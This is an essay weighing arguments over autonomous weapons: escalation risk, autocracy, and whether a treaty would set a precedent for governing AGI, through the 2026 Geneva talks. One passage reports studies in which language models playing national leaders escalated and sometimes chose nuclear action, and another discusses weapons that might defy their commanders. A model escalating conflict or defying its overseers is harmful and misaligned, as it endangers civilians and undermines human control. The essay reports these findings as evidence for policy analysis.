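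Bogosian objected that the same reasoning would count against body armour and army medics. He accepted that governments may care about soldiers' lives out of proportion to the other harms of war, in which case sparing soldiers could lead to more wars. But he asked how many more wars it would take to do harm overall.

If half of those who die in wars are civilians, fully automated armies would halve the deaths in each war, and total deaths would rise only if the number of wars more than doubled. If three-quarters are civilians, total deaths would rise if the number of wars grew by more than a third. In the recent wars that Bogosian reviewed, the civilian share of deaths ranged from 0.3% in the Falklands to between 73% and 84% in Kosovo.

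Bogosian's threshold covers conventional deaths only. If automation led to 50% more wars but halved the direct deaths in each, as he assumed, total direct deaths would fall by a quarter. But there would also be 50% more occasions for a nuclear war to begin, so the nuclear risk would fall only if each war became more than a third less likely to escalate. Bogosian thought wars would become less likely to escalate, because a government can accept money for a destroyed machine but not for dead soldiers.

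There is little evidence on public opinion. The RAND dissertation found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in one proposed scenario. This counts somewhat against the idea that machines make it easier to win public support for war, but leaders may be more willing to start a war even when their publics are not.

Bogosian also pointed out that remotely piloted weapons keep soldiers out of danger just as well, so banning autonomous weapons would not remove the temptation. Aguirre partly conceded this in a footnote, writing that, for the United States at least, piloted micro-drones would provide most of the same advantages except in the "rare circumstances" when an enemy can block the signal. Jamming has since become routine in Ukraine, so those circumstances are much less rare than he expected. Autonomy now adds more to a drone's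 military value than it seemed to in 2020, but a ban would still do little to prevent strikes on countries that cannot jam.

Aguirre had also replied that autonomous weapons are tempting because they are hard to trace and put little at risk. Bogosian asked whether there had been any unclaimed drone attacks and whether autonomy would change that. He suggested that uncertainty about who was responsible might also delay retaliation. He also wondered how weapons could seem safe to their users and yet make dangerous escalation more likely.

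The two claims are compatible. A leader may be right that one raid carries little risk, but wars may still become more common if many leaders reason that way. Uncertainty about who launched a raid could make war less likely by giving the victim time to think, or more likely by leading it to blame the wrong country.

### Evidence from wargames and real crises

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the American research organisation RAND, drew on a wargame, in which players make decisions in a fictional conflict. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, which suggests that leaders might loosen human control just when a crisis is most dangerous. The researchers thought that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially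 signals of de-escalation. Their findings support Aguirre's argument about speed more directly than any of the later experiments described below. The exercise was exploratory, though, so it can show what might happen but not how often.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, found evidence more favourable to Bogosian. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and US Air Force reserve officer, ran seven games with 28 people who had military experience. Each team played American military planners supporting a fictional ally in a border dispute, and had 30 minutes to respond after the ally's enemy shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane and all four people on board had died.

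All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that all three decisions to strike came from the crewed-aircraft games. Two real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

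This is fairly good evidence that losing a machine is less provocative than losing people, but it concerns remotely piloted aircraft. The players had half an hour to think, faced no opposing team, and had lost an aircraft that could not shoot back. Aguirre is worried about armed machines that exchange fire before any planners meet. If a drone has just killed soldiers, their government has no reason for restraint, whether or not the drone had a pilot. Lin-Greenberg also expected restraint to weaken if drone losses mounted, and one of the drone teams planned to protect later flights with fighter jets, which would put crews back in danger.

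Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution*, combines wargames with surveys and historical cases. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports his finding that drones widen the range of situations in which leaders will use force, but that the resulting confrontations often do not escalate. For example, NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but nobody tried to shoot down the three Russian fighter jets that entered Estonian airspace in September 2025. In a talk described in Vercesi's *The Remote Revolution* (2026), Lin-Greenberg expected conflicts to become more frequent but generally less intense.

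Aguirre and Bogosian therefore each seem to be right about part of the problem. More clashes raise nuclear risk, while a smaller chance that each clash escalates lowers it, and Lin-Greenberg's work does not show which effect is larger for a war between nuclear powers. Lin-Greenberg, quoted by Dizikes, asks what will happen when more drones are more autonomous, but leaves the question open. The calming effect he found depends on people having time to notice that only a machine was lost, and full autonomy could take that time away.

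Other experiments concern AI that advises or replaces decision-makers, which Aguirre's post excludes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in a simulated world. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models in 2025. Computer Weekly reports a study of three models in simulated nuclear crises, none of which chose to accommodate the other side, surrender or de-escalate. These results are a good reason to keep language models away from decisions about nuclear war, but they provide very little evidence about the targeting software in a drone.

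### Entrenched autocracy

Aird worried that autonomous weapons could let autocrats rule without popular support, a risk that does not depend on a war between states. He thought the odds of a lasting global totalitarian regime could plausibly be in the same general range as those of some better-known existential catastrophes. The only numerical estimates he knew of came from the economist Bryan Caplan.

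An uprising often succeeds when soldiers or police refuse to suppress it, whereas machines built to obey the ruler would suppress it as ordered. Bogosian noted that military personnel who broke with their governments helped the revolutions in Sudan and Armenia in 2018, and that the army and police forced out Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, in 2019.

Bogosian also saw effects in the other direction. Using machines against a population could provoke a backlash, and highly specialised weapons might leave a government with fewer people to call on. A government that replaces its anti-aircraft gun crews with an automated system, for example, can no longer send those crews to guard a palace against demonstrators. He found only weak reasons to expect autocracies to last longer, but he did find a small but serious risk of extreme ones. Because of that risk, he gave priority to the question of who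 would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise consider the weapons a threat to representative government unless there are careful safeguards.

Bogosian proposed requiring autonomous weapons to refuse to target their own country's people. A democracy might well adopt this rule, but the rulers who most need restraining would have the least reason to. A ban on lethal autonomous weapons also wouldn't cover non-lethal robots that can subdue a crowd, which might serve an autocrat nearly as well.

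One secure dictator is still far from a regime that rules the world indefinitely, and autonomous weapons would only partly explain such a regime. Aird noted that anyone persuaded by his argument might have even more reason to work on surveillance, genetic engineering or global governance than on autonomous weapons.

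## Whether a weapons treaty would help the world govern advanced AI

Aguirre would want states to limit autonomous weapons even if the weapons never caused a catastrophe. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, he calls governing them "a dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI". The argument has four premises:

1. Governing AGI will require agreement among states whose militaries are rivals.
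2. States must build the capacity for such an agreement before they need it.
3. Autonomous weapons are the easiest place to start, because they are unpopular and few companies depend on them.
4. What states learn and agree on there would carry over to AGI.

This argument doesn't depend much on how dangerous the weapons are, because states could learn more about AGI from restraining a fairly harmless weapon than from restraining a terrible one.

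### The parallels and the proposed treaty

Aguirre expects arms races in both autonomous weapons and AGI, and he calls such races "very easy to lose, but very difficult to win". A country loses if it fails to compete or if the competition leaves everyone in more danger. He thinks the second happened when the nuclear powers built far more warheads than deterrence required. He also expects secrecy in both fields, and he thinks the military will certainly be involved in autonomous weapons and may be involved in AGI.

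The technical parallel between autonomous weapons and advanced AI is loss of control. Aguirre argues that early systems are dangerous because they are incompetent and later ones because they are competent. His example is a weapon whose commander gives it an illegal order. A weapon that can refuse may also defy its commanders in other ways, while one that can't refuse lacks a safeguard that human soldiers sometimes provide. He suspects that a weapon able to follow the laws of war properly might need AGI.

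Bogosian replied that a dilemma in designing a weapon is a reason not to build it only if someone shows that militaries will resolve the dilemma badly. Aguirre thought the burden of proof lay with whoever creates a new system for killing people.

The treaty Aguirre wants would first ban slaughterbots, because people could easily abuse them and he thinks they offer major powers little real military advantage. Weapons that defend against missiles and other unmanned objects would very probably stay legal, as would weapons that don't injure anyone. Negotiators would settle the cases in between. For weapons that stayed legal, he suggests rules on their spread and tracking, on identifying who launched an attack, and on human control. He doubts that anything less than an international agreement would reduce the dangers much.

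### Whether AGI will need a deal between militaries

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science and engineering or on profitable services. He didn't see why treaties about warfare would be the right tool in that case. Aguirre agreed that this could well happen and that bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets economic standards, would then matter more. He wanted to prepare for both possibilities.

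Commercial companies have built the leading AI systems, so Pace's scenario fits events to date better than a military project does. Governments would still have to agree with each other, because one country's rules do not bind another country's companies. But the premise then concerns rival governments more than rival armies, so a weapons treaty would be less exact practice for governing advanced AI.

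### Whether the practice would be the right kind

Aguirre argues that institutions able to govern AGI are very unlikely to appear quickly or from nowhere. The bodies that already work on AI tend to leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the questions of national power that he expects to dominate the worst kind of AGI race.

Bogosian wanted to lay the groundwork for developing AGI safely rather than banning it, and he thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons would waste a chance to learn how to build such systems responsibly. Aguirre answered that he wanted adversaries to practise agreeing on which decisions to hand over to machines, and that engineers could still learn from defensive and non-lethal systems.

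Aguirre had written that avoiding a weapons race would set a precedent by recognising that cooperation serves every participant's interests. Aird pointed out that analysts often model arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building the weapons whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. Two governments can therefore recognise that cooperation would benefit them both and still race. Aguirre apologised for writing unclearly and agreed that the key problem is to create a mechanism that makes cooperation possible and stable.

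This concession matters because it means a declaration of shared values would be poor practice for governing advanced AI. The parties would need some way to detect and deter cheating. One commenter suspected that states could develop autonomous weapons in secret more easily than chemical or nuclear ones. Even if inspectors found a way to detect secret drone programs, their methods might not work for AGI, where they would probably look for large concentrations of computer chips.

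### Whether autonomous weapons are the easiest case

Aguirre cited a survey in which about 61% of people opposed autonomous weapons and 22% supported them, and a European poll in which 73% wanted a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned both. He warned that the public understood little about the issue and could easily change its mind. His evidence about AI researchers was stronger. When many leading researchers voted on the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI, the principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons received the most support.

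Bogosian expected defence companies and national security concerns to create strong pressure to keep the weapons. He thought states could agree more easily on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. Aguirre replied that if such agreements were easier, they might also be less useful, because almost nobody cares about a treaty on internet connectivity. He wanted states to show they could agree on something that matters to their militaries.

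If major powers gain little from slaughterbots, a ban looks easy, but it would be weak evidence that they would give up AGI, which they may want very much. A ban on weapons they valued more would set a better precedent but be harder to negotiate. Bogosian conceded that AI weapons looked like a relatively easy subject for military powers in 2020, but he predicted that this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility", as the war in Ukraine has since shown.

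Pace doubted that negotiators could write a workable rule. He compared the task to banning fake news from social media feeds, which everyone supports even though nobody can draw the line. He thought requiring a "human in the loop" was too weak, because little would change if someone in an office pressed "confirm" every time without understanding the system's choices. Aguirre agreed that the line was hard to draw, but said that experts his colleagues had brought together had produced many good ideas. Pace wanted to see a proposal before anyone campaigned for a treaty.

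Oliver Habryka, who also helps to run LessWrong, objected more generally that laws have to be simple and hard to evade, so he thought it quite plausible that every law in this area would be a bad idea. He accused FLI of assuming that some good regulation must exist. Aguirre answered that militaries will have some policy on autonomous weapons whether or not campaigners take part, and that a treaty gives them more policies to choose from, since some restraints make little sense for a country whose rivals have not accepted them. This is a good reply to the idea that doing nothing is neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular treaty would work.

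### Whether success would carry over

Bogosian asked whether the world had learned much from the Ottawa Treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, that would help with AGI, and said he did not know. Aguirre called this the wrong analogy. He preferred the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and thought the world had learned something from it about governing dangerous technology.

The biological convention, which Aguirre chose, is a better comparison than the landmine treaty in one respect, because it bound both superpowers, whereas the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. However, the biological convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The convention shows that rivals can renounce a weapon together but offers little help with the mechanism that Aguirre told Aird was the key problem.

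Pace and Habryka feared that a bad treaty would do harm. Pace thought a burdensome and pointless rule would use up the goodwill of AI companies, which would then resist later rules. Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill towards international agreements was limited, and expected each agreement to make the next one easier. Habryka added that many people, including people at FLI, work on both weapons and AGI, so if they showed poor judgement on one, they would be trusted less on the other. He disliked FLI's viral films for this reason.

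Aguirre thought the comparison with ordinary regulation was mistaken. Arms control treaties bind militaries, and he believed that the conventions on biological weapons and outer space had prevented dangerous races while leaving industry healthy. Habryka disagreed about the space treaty, saying it had left the law on owning asteroids or parts of the moon so unclear that it held back industry. A defender of the treaty blamed later governments for not updating it. Habryka answered that laws are predictably hard to repeal, so the people who write them should take responsibility for their later effects.

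Neither side had much evidence about whether trust carries over from weapons to AI. Aguirre's point about the stakes seems stronger than his examples. A badly designed ban on slaughterbots would probably do modest damage, while an unrestrained arms race might do a great deal.

### An alternative to a treaty

Christian Ruhl agreed with much of Aguirre's account of the risks but thought a legally binding ban was not the most tractable solution. His 2022 Founders Pledge study, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, advises donors who want to reduce these risks. Ruhl also thought the largest campaign groups concentrated on humanitarian harm and neglected the risk of war between great powers.

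He recommended research on strategic risks, including the effects on nuclear stability. He also recommended confidence-building measures among the states most likely to develop and use the weapons, possibly starting with talks between two of them. Such measures, which include sharing information and agreeing on rules for encounters, make rivals less likely to misread each other without requiring anyone to disarm.

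Ruhl's approach suits the danger of accidental escalation better than the danger of cheap drones spreading to small states. Its value as practice for governing AGI is mixed, because the most important governments would start talking but wouldn't learn how to give up something they want.

### The UN talks up to September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries said in September 2025 that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 said so a year later.

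Support has been wider in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records one such vote, though these resolutions are not binding.

Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that in early September 2026 American and Russian opposition made diplomats doubt that the expert group would agree on anything. The next day nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This partly answers Pace, because diplomats wrote a definition, though they had not yet agreed to do anything with it.

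### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. In October, 50 states had called for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to a report in *The Guardian* relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Secretary-General António Guterres asked the conference in a video message for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

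Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted more than three-quarters of the convention's parties as supporters of such an instrument. China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or would accept one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), another summary of *The Guardian*'s reporting.

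Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates held informal talks instead. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among the states that resisted binding rules. France and Germany had joined the October call, but at the conference France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

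The fullest account of the drafting is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, which Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, published. It follows the main proposal as it weakened:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
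| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

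Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states that wanted a treaty gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Under the final decision, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of experts will report in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. She urged countries to start work the following Monday on the strongest instrument they could get. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, called it "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussion for years. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots'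 by 2028* said a protocol was at least still possible.

### The easiest case or the wrong forum

Aguirre described autonomous weapons as the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to cooperate. Six years later, those powers could not even agree to use the word "negotiate". If this was the easiest case, the prospects for an agreement on AGI look poor.

The campaigners instead blame the consensus rule, under which one determined government could block the binding rules that about 100 states wanted. Løvold concludes that those states must now pursue a treaty elsewhere. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told *The Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

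The consensus rule explains why the final text was so weak, but not why so many advanced military powers resisted binding rules. Most of those powers would probably stay outside a treaty that other states wrote without them. Such a treaty could still stigmatise the weapons and protect some civilians, but as a precedent for AGI it would be much like the landmine treaty, the comparison that Aguirre rejected.

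Russia's obstruction may nevertheless matter less for AGI than it did in Geneva. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments could achieve a lot without Russia or a consensus of 128 states. China's stated openness to a protocol is mildly encouraging, although it is not consent to any particular rule. American officials said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. Such talks are closer to Ruhl's approach than to Aguirre's. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, were looking for a consensus text. But the United States still did not want to be bound, which weakens the precedent argument more than the Russian veto does.

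### Industry and AI developers

Aguirre's premise that commercial interests are weak has become much less plausible. In 2020 Aird suggested that companies selling defences against autonomous weapons would oppose a ban because it would reduce demand. Aguirre thought this was probably true, but said that most arms makers would lose only possible future sales. Since then Ukraine has built an industry that makes millions of attack drones a year, some with AI guidance. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to Stanciuc. A treaty would now threaten existing products and military plans.

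AI developers are also less united than they were. Google DeepMind signed FLI's 2018 pledge, but in February 2025 Google revised its published principles to drop a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026 shows that much opposition remains, though it is limited. The department wanted to use the company's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department said it planned neither use but would not let a supplier set such limits, and it designated the company a supply chain risk.

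A leading developer was therefore willing to lose government business over autonomous weapons, which supports Aguirre's view of the industry. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, and accepted that they might later prove critical to national defence. Better engineering could remove that objection, but it would not answer Aguirre's, which is that letting machines decide to kill people is a deep moral error. The department's reaction suggests that a company's refusal is a poor substitute for law.

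### Aguirre's later proposals

Aguirre has since argued for limits on AGI directly. In a comment on the EA Forum, he defended FLI's call for a pause in training the largest AI models. He wrote that the pause was needed because of an out-of-control race without reasonable safety assurances, and that it should end only when developers could show they had removed the risk.

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre goes further and argues that humanity should not build AGI or superintelligence for now and should develop powerful AI tools that people can control. He mainly proposes tracking and capping the computing power used for AI systems and making developers more liable for harm. Governments could adopt these measures without first agreeing on autonomous weapons, so his case for governing AGI no longer depends on the precedent argument.

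The essay also changes Aguirre's disagreement with Bogosian, who had complained that a weapons ban would prepare the world to ban AGI instead of developing it safely. For someone who wants to stop AGI, that is the right preparation. The problem now is that any lessons from a treaty could easily come too late, since the Geneva experts will not report until 2028 and a treaty would take longer still.
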